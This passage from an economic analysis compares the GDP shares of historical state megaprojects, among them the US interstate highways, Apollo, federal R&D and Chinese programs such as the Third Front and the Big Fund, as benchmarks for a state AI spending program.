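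| 1973 | 2.89 | 0.20 |
| 1980 | 4.38 | 0.15 |
| 1990 | 3.90 | 0.07 |
| 1995 | 1.57 | 0.02 |

The agency's table does not specify whether its years are fiscal or calendar. These shares use calendar-year GDP, and using fiscal-year GDP would raise the 1964 peak only to 0.44 percent. The series appears to be complete, because payments from 1953 to 1995 total $113.5 billion, very close to the federal share in the last estimate. Adding the states' contribution of about a tenth brings the 1964 peak to 0.47 percent.

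Federal highway spending stayed between 0.29 and 0.42 percent of GDP every year from 1959 to 1971. The share drifted downward after 1964 because the fuel tax was a fixed amount per gallon, which Congress left at four cents until 1983. Spending in dollars held up well, but the economy kept growing and prices kept rising.

### What the published 2 percent counts

Tunguz's *Just how much are we spending on AI?*, which compares AI spending with earlier American projects, lists "Interstate Highways" at 2.0 percent of GDP in 1964. Its list of sources has no entry for the highways, but the number can be reconstructed from total road spending. Two percent of GDP in 1964 was $13.7 billion, and the Federal Highway Administration reports that federal, state and local governments spent $13.727 billion on all roads that year.

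| Spending on all roads, 1964 | $ billion | Share of GDP (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Construction and other capital spending | 8.24 | 1.20 |
| Maintenance and traffic services | 3.06 | 0.45 |
| Administration, research, police and safety | 1.16 | 0.17 |
| Interest and repayment of bonds | 1.27 | 0.19 |
| Total | 13.73 | 2.01 |

The 2 percent therefore includes snow clearing on village streets and the salaries of highway police. It also counts some roads twice, once when a government borrowed to build them and again when it repaid the bonds. The interstates made up less than a quarter of the total. By coincidence, their entire estimated cost of $128.9 billion also equals about 2 percent of GDP in 1991, but that cost covers more than thirty years of construction.

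Total road spending was already 1.7 percent of GDP in 1955, the year before the act, so most of the 2 percent was not new. Capital spending on roads rose from 1.0 to 1.2 percent of GDP between 1955 and 1964, while interstate spending grew from almost nothing to nearly 0.5 percent. Measured as a share of GDP, more than half of the interstate program therefore replaced other road construction. States had been borrowing heavily to build major roads, including toll roads, and the act made such roads much cheaper for them. A state AI program could likewise replace some private investment instead of adding to it.

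### From Sputnik to the moon landing

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957. Congress created NASA the next year, but the agency was small at first, with an appropriation of $524 million for fiscal 1960. NASA considered a crewed moon landing as early as 1959 but did not yet have approval to attempt one.

On April 12, 1961, the Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin became the first person in space. Later that month, according to The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?*, President Kennedy asked whether the United States could beat the Soviets to the moon, or whether another space program "promises dramatic results in which we could win." NASA could answer quickly because of its earlier studies. A landing had a great advantage as a goal because it would need a much larger rocket than either country had, so the Soviet Union's lead in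 rocket power would matter less. In May, Kennedy asked Congress to commit the country to landing a man on the moon before the end of the decade.

Congress almost doubled NASA's appropriation for fiscal 1962 and doubled it again for fiscal 1963. James Webb, NASA's administrator, cultivated political allies who could sustain the agency's funding, according to American Spacecraft's *Gearing Up for Project Apollo*. NASA and its contractors employed 46,700 people in 1960 and 411,000 in 1965, when nine out of ten worked for contractors.

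American politicians took the Soviet threat behind Apollo seriously, but it was a threat to prestige and future military control of space, not an invasion. In response, they raised spending by less than 1 percent of GDP, compared with about 8 percent in the defense build-up that followed the invasion of South Korea.

### What Apollo and NASA cost each year

A historical data book from NASA (2023), with figures as of 1968, separates what Congress appropriated from what the agency paid out. American Spacecraft's *Appendix H* gives the direct funding for Apollo alone. Its 1964 total mistakenly repeats the 1963 total, so the table uses the sum of the individual items for 1964. The 1969 appropriation comes from the *Aeronautics and Space Report of the President*. The GDP shares use the same estimate of fiscal-year GDP as the wartime budgets.

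| Fiscal year | NASA appropriation ($ billion) | NASA payments ($ billion) | Apollo direct funding ($ billion) | NASA payments (percent of GDP) | Apollo (percent of GDP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1961 | 0.96 | 0.74 | 0.001 | 0.13 | under 0.01 |
| 1962 | 1.83 | 1.26 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.03 |
| 1963 | 3.67 | 2.55 | 0.62 | 0.41 | 0.10 |
| 1964 | 5.10 | 4.17 | 2.23 | 0.63 | 0.34 |
| 1965 | 5.25 | 5.09 | 2.61 | 0.71 | 0.37 |
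| 1966 | 5.18 | 5.93 | 2.97 | 0.76 | 0.38 |
| 1967 | 4.97 | 5.43 | 2.92 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| 1968 | 4.59 | 4.72 | 2.56 | 0.52 | 0.28 |
| 1969 | 3.99 | not listed | 2.03 | – | 0.21 |

The jump in Apollo funding between 1963 and 1964 is partly an artifact, because the 1963 figure leaves out most of the work on the Saturn rockets. Adding the rocket contracts listed in NASA's data book would bring the 1963 figure to about $1.1 billion.

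Estimates of Apollo's total cost also differ. The Planetary Society puts it at $25.8 billion from 1960 to 1973, of which $20.6 billion went directly to rockets, spacecraft and operations. The other $5.2 billion paid for buildings, NASA salaries and overhead. Rockets were the largest item, at $9.4 billion. In *A new accounting for Apollo*, Dreier cites the $25.4 billion total that NASA gave Congress in 1973. The Congressional Research Service uses $19.4 billion, which is close to the direct cost alone.

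The federal government spent $42 billion on the interstate highways from 1957 to 1973, about 1.6 times the full cost of Apollo.

### Why Apollo's published share runs from 0.4 to 0.8 percent

The sources all use figures from around 1966, but they count different parts of NASA's budget.

| Source | Published share (percent) | What the figure covers | Calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congressional Research Service | 0.4 | Direct funding for Apollo | $3.0 billion / $778 billion = 0.38 percent |
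| Carey | about 0.5 | Roughly NASA's research and development budget | $4.5 billion / $815 billion = 0.55 percent |
| Tunguz | 0.7 | All NASA payments, with calendar-year GDP | $5.93 billion / $813 billion = 0.73 percent |
| Berg and Ho | 0.8 | Probably all NASA payments, with fiscal-year GDP | $5.93 billion / $778 billion = 0.76 percent |

Congress appropriated $5.18 billion for NASA in 1966, according to the agency's data book, made up of $4.53 billion for research and development, $584 million for administration and $60 million for construction. Carey and the Congressional Research Service both treat the $4.5 billion for research and development as the agency's total, which has caused confusion about its budget. NASA spent $5.93 billion that year, more than its appropriation, because it was still paying for contracts from earlier years.

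Berg and Ho do not show how they arrived at 0.8 percent. Dividing the 1964 appropriation by that year's GDP would also give 0.8 percent. The 0.7 percent in Tunguz covers all of NASA too, although the table labels it "Apollo Program."

Apollo's peak was probably a little higher than 0.4 percent of GDP. Including a proportional share of buildings, salaries and overhead would raise it to 0.48 percent. That is an upper estimate, since NASA did most of its construction earlier, with an appropriation of $776 million in fiscal 1963. The *Aeronautics and Space Report* puts space funding for all federal agencies at $6.97 billion in fiscal 1966, or 0.9 percent of GDP, about a quarter of which went to the Department of Defense.

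Apollo's peak of between 0.4 and 0.5 percent of GDP is the right benchmark for a forecaster who wants a single program with one goal. The 0.8 percent peak covers all of NASA, which also launched weather satellites and probes to Mars. Neither peak lasted long. NASA's payments averaged 0.71 percent of GDP in the three highest years, fiscal 1965 to 1967, and its commitments over its first decade came to only about 0.5 percent of national product.

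### The decline before the first landing

By the time Apollo 11 landed on July 20, 1969, NASA's annual appropriation had fallen by 24 percent from its peak, and direct funding for Apollo by 32 percent. The workforce had started to shrink even earlier, from 411,000 in 1965 to 246,200 in the middle of 1968.

Apollo Explorer's *Chariots for Apollo*, the official history of the Apollo spacecraft, reports that the program had lost much of its emotional support in Congress and among the public by 1966, partly because NASA's successes had led many Americans to think the country had already won the space race. President Johnson's new social programs and the war in Vietnam also competed for money. NASA asked for $5.58 billion for fiscal 1967. Johnson cut the request to $5.01 billion, and Congress cut it slightly more.

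The yearly budget votes suggest that enthusiasm had weakened before then. Congress gave NASA all it asked for in fiscal 1961 but cut the fiscal 1964 request by $612 million, or 11 percent, only two years after Kennedy's speech. It made small cuts for the next three years, then cut the fiscal 1968 request by 10 percent.

Lost support explains only part of the decline. A development program normally costs the most several years before its main event, when engineers are designing and testing the equipment. The Planetary Society argues that Apollo succeeded partly because it received this money early. The fiscal 1967 cuts hardly affected Apollo and fell instead on Apollo Applications, a plan to use the same rockets and spacecraft for later missions. Apollo's funding would therefore have fallen in the late 1960s even with strong public support, but NASA might have kept its overall budget if Congress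 had wanted another project of the same size.

Congress did not, and the goal that had made Apollo easy to defend gave little reason to continue once astronauts had reached the moon. NASA's 1973 budget proposal stated that the program had met its objectives and that "FY 1974 funding is not required." Artemis, the current American moon program, has had no shock comparable to Gagarin's flight to motivate it. *3 charts that show how Artemis compares to Apollo* (Dreier, 2026) puts its expected cost through the first landing at roughly $105 billion, compared with about $290 billion for Apollo, both in 2025 dollars.

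### Two programs of similar size but different lifespans

The two programs had similar peaks, but the government kept up its spending on highways for much longer.

| | Interstate highways | Apollo |
|---|---|---|
| Federal cost at peak | 0.42 percent of GDP | 0.38 percent of GDP, direct costs only |
| Years at half the peak share or more | 15 (1958 to 1972) | 6 (1964 to 1969) |
| Financing | Fuel and vehicle taxes in a trust fund | Annual appropriations from general revenue |
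| Life of the main assets | Decades, with maintenance | One flight for each rocket |
| Main users | Drivers and freight companies | The federal government |

The difference in financing mattered most when other demands on the budget grew. Between 1966 and 1970, with the Vietnam War at its height, federal spending on the interstates rose by 6 percent while NASA's appropriation fell by 28 percent. The law reserved fuel tax revenue for roads, whereas NASA had to compete for funding each year with the war and Medicare. Apollo could not have relied on a similar trust fund because it had no large group of users to tax.

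The highways also kept their value when spending slowed, because a state that finished half of a route in 1965 could open that half to traffic and build the rest later. A partly built moon rocket was useless, so Congress had a reason to protect Apollo until the landing but not afterward. The last Saturn V flew in 1973, and Apollo's remaining benefits were mostly knowledge, prestige and the launch facilities.

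The interstates are still in daily use after seventy years. TRIP, a transportation research group that favors more highway spending and whose sponsors include road builders, estimates in *America's Interstate Highway System at 70* (2026) that the system saves Americans $65 billion a year, or about 0.2 percent of GDP, through safer roads and less congestion. Drivers stood to benefit directly from each new section, so the program kept its supporters as long as gaps in the network remained.

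## 1940 to 2026: federal research and development as a share of GDP

Total federal spending on research and development peaked at 1.86 percent of GDP in 1964, when it included most of Apollo and all the research behind new weapons. It has since fallen to about 0.6 percent, so a state AI program costing 1 percent of GDP would be larger than today's entire federal research and development budget.

### What counts as research and development

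The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding* (2026) sets out the White House budget office definitions that federal agencies use to report their research. Basic research is done to gain knowledge without a specific application in mind, while applied research is done to gain knowledge for a practical purpose. Experimental development uses existing knowledge to create or improve products and processes. Agencies report research buildings and major equipment separately.

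In fiscal 2017 the budget office stopped counting "non-experimental" development, which mostly means improvements to systems already in service, as research and development. The Aspen Economic Strategy Group's *Seven Recent Developments in US Science Funding* (2023) puts this spending at $44.2 billion in fiscal 2022, or 37 percent of the Pentagon's research and development budget. That is about 0.17 percent of GDP, so comparing an old budget table with a new one can make the long decline look steeper than it was. The totals also leave out tax relief for companies' own research, which cost the government about $22 billion in 2018.

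The longest consistent series comes from the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics, a statistical agency within the National Science Foundation that surveys organizations that fund and conduct research. The table uses the center's *Long-Term Trends Show Decline in Federally Funded R&D* (2025).

| Year | Federally funded (percent of GDP) | Business-funded (percent of GDP) | All research and development (percent of GDP) |
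|---|---|---|---|
| 1953 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 1.33 |
| 1960 | 1.64 | 0.83 | 2.53 |
| 1964 | 1.86 | 0.86 | 2.79 |
| 1970 | 1.40 | 0.97 | 2.45 |
| 1980 | 1.05 | 1.08 | 2.21 |
| 1985 | 1.21 | 1.34 | 2.64 |
| 2000 | 0.66 | 1.81 | 2.61 |
| 2009 | 0.87 | 1.70 | 2.78 |
| 2023 | 0.62 | 2.56 | 3.39 |

Federal research and development stayed above 1 percent of GDP every year from 1956 to 1990. After inflation, federal spending on it was almost twice as large in 2024 as in 1964, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *U.S. R&D Totaled $937 Billion in 2023*, but the economy had grown about five and a half times.

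### The war years and the postwar dip

The Foundation's record starts in 1953, so earlier shares have to come from sources that are hard to compare. FRED has a Bureau of Economic Analysis series that goes back to 1929, but it combines government and private research. *The Budget for Fiscal Year 2007, Historical Tables* separates federal research, but only from 1949.

| Year | All research and development (percent of GDP) | Federal part (percent of GDP) |
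|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 0.5 | about 0.1 |
| 1944 | 0.9 | up to 0.7 |
| 1949 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| 1951 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| 1953 | 1.3 | 0.7 |

The federal figures for 1940 and 1944 are rough estimates. Nintil's *US Federal R&D spending decline* quotes the economists Jonathan Gruber and Simon Johnson as writing that federal research funding grew twentyfold between 1940 and 1964. If they meant growth in nominal dollars, federal research in 1940 would have exceeded $0.6 billion, which is more than the Bureau's figure of $0.5 billion for the whole country. If they meant growth as a share of GDP, the 1940 share would have been about 0.09 percent, which is much more plausible. The 1944 estimate assumes that private research spending stayed at its 1940 level in dollars. It probably grew, so the true federal share was probably below 0.7 percent.

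The agency most associated with the wartime rise was the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), which grew out of a committee that the engineer Vannevar Bush persuaded President Roosevelt to create in June 1940. *America, Jump-Started* (Gross and Sampat 2023) describes how OSRD contracted companies and universities to do research, when Washington had previously funded very little research outside agriculture. Its contractors developed microwave radar and helped make mass-produced penicillin possible. But its contracts totaled only just over $9 billion in 2022 dollars, or roughly 0.06 percent of GDP a year.

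Most of the wartime increase therefore came from elsewhere, and how much depends on how the Bureau counted the atomic bomb. The Manhattan Project took about 0.4 percent of GDP in 1944. If the Bureau counted all of it as research, the project made up more than half of the federal total that year. But research was only 9 percent of the project's cost, and if the Bureau counted only that part, the project made up about a twentieth of the total.

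The postwar dip also partly reflects a change in data sources. Federal research was 0.3 to 0.4 percent of GDP in fiscal 1949 to 1951, and 73 to 81 percent of it went to defense. By 1953 its share of GDP had apparently doubled. Korean War rearmament explains some of this increase, but some probably comes from the change in sources, because the budget tables record what agencies paid and the Foundation's surveys mostly record what laboratories and companies spent. There is another suspicious jump in 1956, when federal and business research each grew by about a third.

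### What the wartime contracts left behind

Gross and Sampat studied whether OSRD's contracts had lasting effects on American invention. They collected records of all 2,254 contracts and identified 3,137 patented inventions that the office had funded, including some from the Manhattan Project. They divided the country into clusters, each covering one technology area in one county, such as communications in Middlesex County, Massachusetts, the home of MIT's wartime radar laboratory. For each cluster, they calculated the share of patents from 1941 to 1948 that OSRD had funded. They then compared patenting from 1930 to 1970 in clusters with high and low shares.

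Before 1940, patenting grew at about the same rate in the heavily funded clusters as in the others. In the heavily funded clusters, it rose during the war, fell back when the contracts ended, and grew rapidly in the 1950s. By 1970, the most heavily funded clusters were producing 40 to 50 percent more patents a year than clusters with no OSRD patents. Gross and Sampat also report that doubling a cluster's OSRD share was associated with 20 percent more patents by 1960 and 30 percent more by 1970. They appear to read these figures directly from coefficients in a regression where both variables are logarithms. If so, the increases associated with a doubling would be about 15 and 23 percent.

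Gross and Sampat conclude that the contracts created local concentrations of skilled people and companies, which then attracted more of both. Wartime contractors and patents that cited wartime inventions did not account for most of the later growth, and clusters that received little government research money after the war grew about as much as those that received a lot. In 1980, counties that had produced OSRD patents had roughly 90 percent more jobs in the related electronics industries than counties that had not, although the data don't show how the two groups compared before the war.

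Some of this growth may have moved from one place to another. Patenting declined after the war in the clusters that had received the least OSRD money, and all the gains came from the 5 percent of counties that had been the most inventive in the 1930s. To check for a national effect, Gross and Sampat compared the United States with Britain and France. Patenting in the technologies that OSRD had funded most heavily grew over 50 percent more in the United States. That supports a national gain, though the war had damaged both European economies.

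There is strong evidence that a short program can redirect a country's research for decades, but it only weakly supports large budgets because OSRD cost so little. Gross and Sampat doubt that their results apply directly to today's larger and more global research system. They also credit the way OSRD connected researchers with manufacturers and military users, which a government could fail to copy however much it spent.

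### Defense and space at the peak

NASA spent 0.63 percent of GDP in fiscal 1964, including some administration and construction. That was equivalent to about a third of all federal research spending, and defense took most of the rest. Nintil finds that federal research outside defense and space fell by less than half from its peak to its lowest point, while the full series fell by about two-thirds. In fiscal 2025, research outside the Pentagon and NASA was about $89 billion, or 0.3 percent of GDP, by the Congressional Research Service's figures. If research outside defense and space never exceeded twice that share, defense and space made up at least two-thirds of the 1964 peak. The true proportion was probably higher, because some energy research was for nuclear weapons.

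The government also relied much more on companies in 1964 than it does now. Businesses carried out 57 percent of federally funded research that year, and universities 8 percent. In 2024 businesses carried out 19 percent and universities 31 percent, while the government's own laboratories and the research centers it funds did most of the rest. At the peak, therefore, the government was largely paying contractors to develop missiles, aircraft and spacecraft. A state AI program would probably resemble that spending more than today's research budget, which supports a lot of medical research at universities.

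Nintil argues against returning research spending to its historical share of GDP, because that share reflected defense and space spending during the Cold War and the space race, which were abnormal. But Nintil accepts that the old peak shows what the economy could sustain. This second point is enough for forecasters of AI spending if they also expect a rivalry as intense as the one that produced the peak.

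### Business research overtakes federal research

In 1964 the federal government funded 67 percent of American research and development, and business funded 31 percent. Business funding overtook federal funding in 1980, and by 2022 business provided 75 percent and the federal government 18 percent. Total research and development spending reached a higher share of GDP than at the height of the space race because business funding tripled as a share of GDP.

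Company research does not fully replace federal research. In 2019, business paid for 87 percent of experimental development but only 33 percent of basic research, while the federal government paid for 11 percent of development and 41 percent of basic research, according to the Aspen Economic Strategy Group. The business figures are also less precise than they look. In the 2023 survey, some companies removed spending that did not meet the definition of research, which noticeably lowered the national total.

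Business research and development reached $765 billion in 2024, according to SSTI's *Useful Stats*, more than twice what a federal program of 1 percent of GDP would cost. The president controlled most of the country's research money in the 1960s but controls less than a fifth today, so a large state AI program would have to work with private laboratories or compete with them for staff.

### The budgets for fiscal 2026 and 2027

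Federal research funding was $202.3 billion in fiscal 2024 and an estimated $192.2 billion in fiscal 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service. President Trump requested $181.4 billion for fiscal 2026, including $37.1 billion for military research from a separate law. Congress gave each of the five largest research agencies more than he requested, and gave the National Science Foundation more than twice his request. It added $4.9 billion for the Pentagon compared with the year before, and made small cuts at NASA, the Foundation and the Department of Energy.

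Applying those changes to the 2025 estimate gives about $197 billion for fiscal 2026, or 0.6 percent of GDP. Adding all $37.1 billion from the separate law would raise the share to about 0.7 percent. These figures are rough because the Pentagon's accounts include non-experimental development, which the government-wide total leaves out.

For fiscal 2027 the president requested $1.5 trillion for defense, an increase of 42 percent, and $660 billion for other annually approved programs, a cut of 10 percent, according to Harvard's *President Trump Releases FY27 Budget Request* (2026). Research accounts for $33.7 billion of the $73 billion in domestic cuts, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *The President’s FY27 Budget Request*. The National Science Foundation's budget would fall from $8.8 billion to $4.0 billion, according to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age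 of Science* (2026). Even the Pentagon's budget would cut basic research by $3 billion and applied research by $1 billion, according to CSIS's *Innovation Lightbulb*. Congress rejected similar cuts the year before, so the request is a poor forecast of actual spending, but it shows that an administration can plan a very large military build-up while cutting research.

### Using the series as a benchmark for AI

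One percent of GDP is now about $330 billion, roughly 1.6 times all federal research funding in fiscal 2024. Returning to the 1964 peak share would cost about $400 billion a year more than the government now spends on research. Adding an AI program of 1 percent of GDP to existing research would use most of that $400 billion and keep the total below the 1964 share.

The historical speed of growth is a tighter limit. Federal R&D spending took nine years, from 1955 to 1964, to grow by one percentage point of GDP, even though Sputnik and Gagarin's flight alarmed Congress. Apart from the doubtful jump in 1956, the share never rose by more than 0.2 points in a year. A government that tried to raise spending faster would also lose part of the money to higher pay for the same researchers.

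Both comparisons assume that AI spending is research, but most of it would be construction and equipment. The budget office defines a research facility as a building "necessary for the execution of an R&D program," and its cost can include the land and a sewer line. A federal data center could qualify if it trained experimental models, but not if it only ran finished models for government agencies. Many data centers do both, and their operators can move chips from one use to the other within hours. The White House's long-run table avoids this problem because it covers only the conduct of research and excludes buildings.

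If 80 percent of the budget went to hardware, as Berg and Ho assume, a program of 1 percent of GDP would add at most 0.2 percent of GDP to spending on the conduct of research. That is about $66 billion a year, or a third of the current federal research budget. The 1964 peak is a reasonable test of whether the country could absorb that increase. The Manhattan Project's plants and the Pentagon's weapons purchases are better precedents for the other $264 billion, which would go to hardware.

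## 1964 to 2026: Chinese state megaprojects

China's largest state program of the past sixty years was the Third Front, which built heavy industry deep in the interior in case of war and took about 4.5 percent of GDP a year. The country's famous dams cost 0.1 percent of GDP a year or less. Chinese companies will spend about 0.65 percent of GDP on AI infrastructure in 2026. The shares below use China's official GDP, which was about 140 trillion yuan in 2025.

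### The bomb and the satellite

China decided to build an atomic bomb in 1955 and tested one on October 16, 1964. The encyclopedia article *Nuclear weapons of China* cites scholars who think American nuclear threats during the first Taiwan Strait crisis prompted the decision. The Soviet Union helped greatly at first, but China did most of the work alone, according to Publishers Weekly's review of *China Builds the Bomb*, a history by John Lewis and Xue Litai.

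Space Daily's *60 Years Since Launch of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Program* reports a Western estimate that the program cost $4.1 billion, which was about 10 billion yuan at the official exchange rate. Spread over 1955 to 1964, that is 0.8 to 0.9 percent of GDP a year, about four times the Manhattan Project's average share.

This percentage is uncertain because Western analysts could not see Chinese accounts. In *What Has Their Bomb Cost the Chinese?* (Barnett 1966), a US Army engineer estimated the dollar cost of building and running the facilities such a program was known to need. Like the CIA's dollar figures for Soviet defense, such an estimate can overprice labor, but it can also understate the burden if China had to spend heavily to make advanced equipment.

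According to the CIA's *Cost of the Program*, the money spent on the bomb was a smaller burden than the use of scientists, design engineers and high-quality machinery. The chemical industry also needed these, so the program limited the supply of fertilizer to farms. Official guidelines of July 1958, quoted in *Why Was The Chinese Nuclear Program So Efficient?*, stated that other reconstruction projects would "have to take second place." The Manhattan Project had a similar claim on scarce materials, but in a much richer country.

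China tested a hydrogen bomb in 1967 and launched its first satellite in 1970. The $4.1 billion estimate appears to cover work up to the first nuclear test in 1964, so it leaves out most of the later spending. Reliable totals for that spending are hard to find.

### The Third Front

In 1964 China's leaders feared an American attack as the war in Vietnam grew, and by 1969 Chinese troops were fighting Soviet troops on the northern border. Most Chinese industry stood near the coast or in the northeast, within easy reach of both enemies. *The Third Front*, by the economist Barry Naughton, describes the government's response, which it kept top secret for years, as a massive investment program in the remote southwest and west to create a self-sufficient industrial base that could keep working through a war.

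China invested 205 billion yuan in the Third Front region between 1964 and 1980, according to the encyclopedia article *Third Front (China)*. This was 39 percent of national investment in basic industry and infrastructure, and about 4.5 percent of GDP over those years. *Afterlives of the Third Front* (2024) gives nearly the same share of the national construction budget, citing Naughton.

Some of that money would have gone to the interior anyway. Batson (2020), in *China's security fears and the Cold War economy*, finds that the target provinces received 30 percent or less of national investment before and after the campaign, and around 50 percent during it. If 30 percent was normal, the campaign redirected 9 to 20 percent of national investment, depending on whether their share during it was 39 or 50 percent. That is 1 to 2.3 percent of GDP a year, a better guide to what a new program might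 add.

The effort shrank as the threat faded. Naughton dates the main program from 1964 to 1971, just before President Nixon's visit to Beijing, although investment continued for years afterward. Chinese writers later discussed the program's huge costs and the problems it left behind. Some of the plants lasted, and Batson mentions the Panzhihua steelworks as one still doing well.

### Dams and railways

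The later megaprojects were for economic development. The Three Gorges Dam, formally begun in 1994, was meant to control floods, generate electricity and improve shipping on the Yangtze. It cost roughly 200 billion yuan, including the resettlement of more than a million people. In July 2025 the government began building a cascade of hydropower stations on the Yarlung Tsangpo in Tibet, with a budget of about 1.2 trillion yuan. That is six times the cost of the Three Gorges Dam in yuan, but the economy is so much larger that the annual cost is about the same share of GDP.

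High-speed rail was a much bigger commitment. China opened its first line for trains faster than 300 kilometers an hour in 2008, and the high-speed network had grown to about 50,000 kilometers by the end of 2025. Construction surged after the 2008 financial crisis, when the government used railways to support employment. Investment in all railways reached about 840 billion yuan in 2010, or 2 percent of GDP. That total includes ordinary lines and trains, so high-speed rail alone probably peaked between 1 and 1.5 percent of GDP.

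| Program | Period | Cost | Share of GDP (percent) | Main motive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 1955 to 1964 | about $4.1 billion | 0.8 to 0.9 in an average year | Military threat |
| Third Front | 1964 to 1980 | 205 billion yuan | 4.5 in an average year, of which 1 to 2.3 was redirected | Military threat |
| Three Gorges Dam | 1994 to about 2009 | about 200 billion yuan | just under 0.1 in an average year | Development |
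| All railways | 2010 | about 840 billion yuan | 2.0 in the peak year | Development and economic stimulus |
| Yarlung Tsangpo dams | from 2025 | 1.2 trillion yuan (planned) | under 0.1 a year if built over ten years | Development |

China has spent more than 1 percent of GDP a year on railways without a military threat to motivate it. The state railway company borrowed to pay for much of the network, and the lines, like the American interstates, were useful before the network was complete. Data centers could follow the same pattern. The Third Front is the closer precedent for a secret program driven by fear of war.

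### The Big Fund

China has both motives for its semiconductor program, since chips are a commercial product that the United States can withhold. The program's best-known instrument is the National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, or "Big Fund," financed chiefly by the Ministry of Finance and the China Development Bank. Wang's *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* lists three rounds of capital: 138.7 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024. The recipients include SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker.

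The Big Fund's three rounds total 687 billion yuan. Even if the fund had invested all of it by the end of 2025, the average would be only about 0.06 percent of GDP a year. Local governments and state banks also support chipmakers, so the fund alone is a poor measure of China's effort in semiconductors.

The fund belongs to a much larger group of government guidance funds, which buy stakes in companies in priority industries. Stanford SCCEI's *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China* reports that government venture funds put $912 billion into strategic industries over the past decade, or roughly 0.6 percent of GDP a year. Wang reports that nearly a quarter of guidance-fund capital went to AI-related companies between 2000 and 2023. Applying that fraction to the Stanford total suggests state equity investment in AI of about 0.15 percent of GDP a year, though the two sources cover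 different periods.

The funds' announced sizes are much less reliable. By the end of 2020, the funds had raised only 5.65 trillion yuan, about half their combined target of 11.5 trillion, according to the study *Red Ink* (DiPippo, Mazzocco and Kennedy 2022), published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS).

### Why estimates of industrial policy run from 1.7 to 4.9 percent

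Several groups have estimated the total support the Chinese state gives favored companies. DiPippo and colleagues put it at 1.71 trillion yuan for 2019, or at least 1.73 percent of GDP. By the same method, South Korea spent 0.67 percent, the next highest share among the eight economies they studied, and the United States spent 0.39 percent (The Wall Street Journal, 2022). In *Industrial Policy in China*, Garcia-Macia, Kothari and Tao (2025) of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) estimated the cost at about 4 percent of GDP a year.

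The CSIS total is deliberately low. Companies listed on a stock exchange publish the subsidies and tax refunds they receive, but most private Chinese companies are not listed. DiPippo and colleagues scaled up the figures for listed state firms to cover all state firms, but they counted only listed private companies because the government doesn't publish the total revenue of private companies. They also left out government purchasing and rules that keep foreign competitors out of the market.

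Cheap credit was the largest item in the comparison, at 0.52 percent of GDP. This estimate is based mainly on the lower interest rates that state firms pay, and the method used gives about half of what earlier IMF work found. Using the IMF's credit figure would raise the total to about 2.2 percent of GDP.

Most of the remaining gap probably comes from private companies that publish no accounts. Garcia-Macia and colleagues also used listed companies' financial reports, along with the land registry, but estimated a cost for the whole economy. Scott Kennedy, who co-wrote the CSIS estimate, later changed some of its assumptions and got 4.9 percent, according to The Wire China, which moved the figure from below the IMF's to above it.

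About 4 percent of GDP is the more useful estimate of total support, and 1.7 percent is a good lower limit. Neither is a precedent for a single program, since the money is spread over many industries and much of it is tax relief. An AI program costing 1 percent of GDP would equal a quarter of all the industrial support counted in the IMF paper. The paper also estimates that the policies lower China's productivity by about 1.2 percent by directing labor and capital to the wrong companies.

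### Why Chinese shares are hard to compare with American ones

Planners set most Chinese prices until the 1980s. They kept food and raw materials cheap and factory goods expensive, so a program that bought machinery looked larger as a share of GDP than it would have at market prices. Wages were very low, which made digging tunnels and laying track look cheap. The Third Front needed both machinery and construction labor, so its measured share of GDP could be too high or too low.

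In recent decades the main problem has been that Chinese banks provide much of the funding that government budgets provide elsewhere. Majority state-owned banks hold about 60 percent of bank assets, and bank loans made up 71 percent of corporate credit in 2021, according to DiPippo and colleagues. They found that state firms pay about half a percentage point less on loans than private firms. An estimate of subsidies would therefore count only 0.5 billion yuan a year on a loan of 100 billion yuan, much as the US budget records only the expected loss on a federal loan.

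Local governments also borrow heavily, often through companies they own, and the cost may not reach any budget for years. Rhodium Group's *The Mountain is High, the Lead Investor is Far Away* explains that banks prefer to renew bad local loans because writing them off would reduce the profits they use to build capital. The same study shows that estimates of the state's role in investment depend heavily on whether state firms are counted. Government-led funds supplied 41 percent of the capital in Chinese private equity and venture funds in 2023, or 78 percent with state firms included.

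China also invests more than 40 percent of its GDP, about twice the American share. A program costing 1 percent of GDP would take about a fortieth of Chinese investment, compared with about a twentieth of American investment. Beijing could therefore supply a large program with builders, steel and power equipment by redirecting investment, as it did for the Third Front, with less need to cut household consumption.

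Forecasters who convert a Chinese share of GDP into dollars must also choose an exchange rate. The industrial support that CSIS counted was worth $248 billion at market rates but $407 billion when adjusted for China's lower prices. The higher figure is better for concrete and electricians' wages, but the lower figure is correct for imported chips, which cost the same in dollars everywhere.

### What China spends on AI

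The best recent estimate is in Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing* (September 2026), which forecasts that Chinese investment in AI infrastructure will double in 2026 to 932 billion yuan ($139 billion). That is 15 to 20 percent of American investment in dollars, and about a quarter of it as a share of GDP.

Rhodium's coverage is somewhat unclear. It names thirteen companies, including Alibaba, Tencent, Huawei and the three state telecom operators, but not ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Yet it describes ByteDance's higher spending plan as the largest contributor to this year's growth. *ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom* (Feng, 2026) reports that the company has also given domestic chips a larger share of its budget.

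Company accounts support a total of this size. Alibaba invested 67.7 billion yuan and Tencent 52.8 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to *阿里+腾讯，一个季度在AI上砸了1000亿* (2026), an analysis on the Chinese business site Huxiu. It estimates that at least 80 percent of this went to AI, and that with ByteDance included, the three companies' AI investment that quarter may have been close to 150 billion yuan. At that pace they would spend 600 billion in a year, leaving about 330 billion of Rhodium's total for everyone else.

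| Spending | Amount (billion yuan) | Share of GDP (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Company investment in AI infrastructure, 2026 | 932 | about 0.65 |
| Expected investment in computing networks, average year, 2026 to 2030 | 800 | about 0.55 |
| Reported state-backed data center plan, total | about 2,000 | 1.4 (cumulative) |
| National AI Industry Investment Fund, total | 60 | 0.04 (cumulative) |
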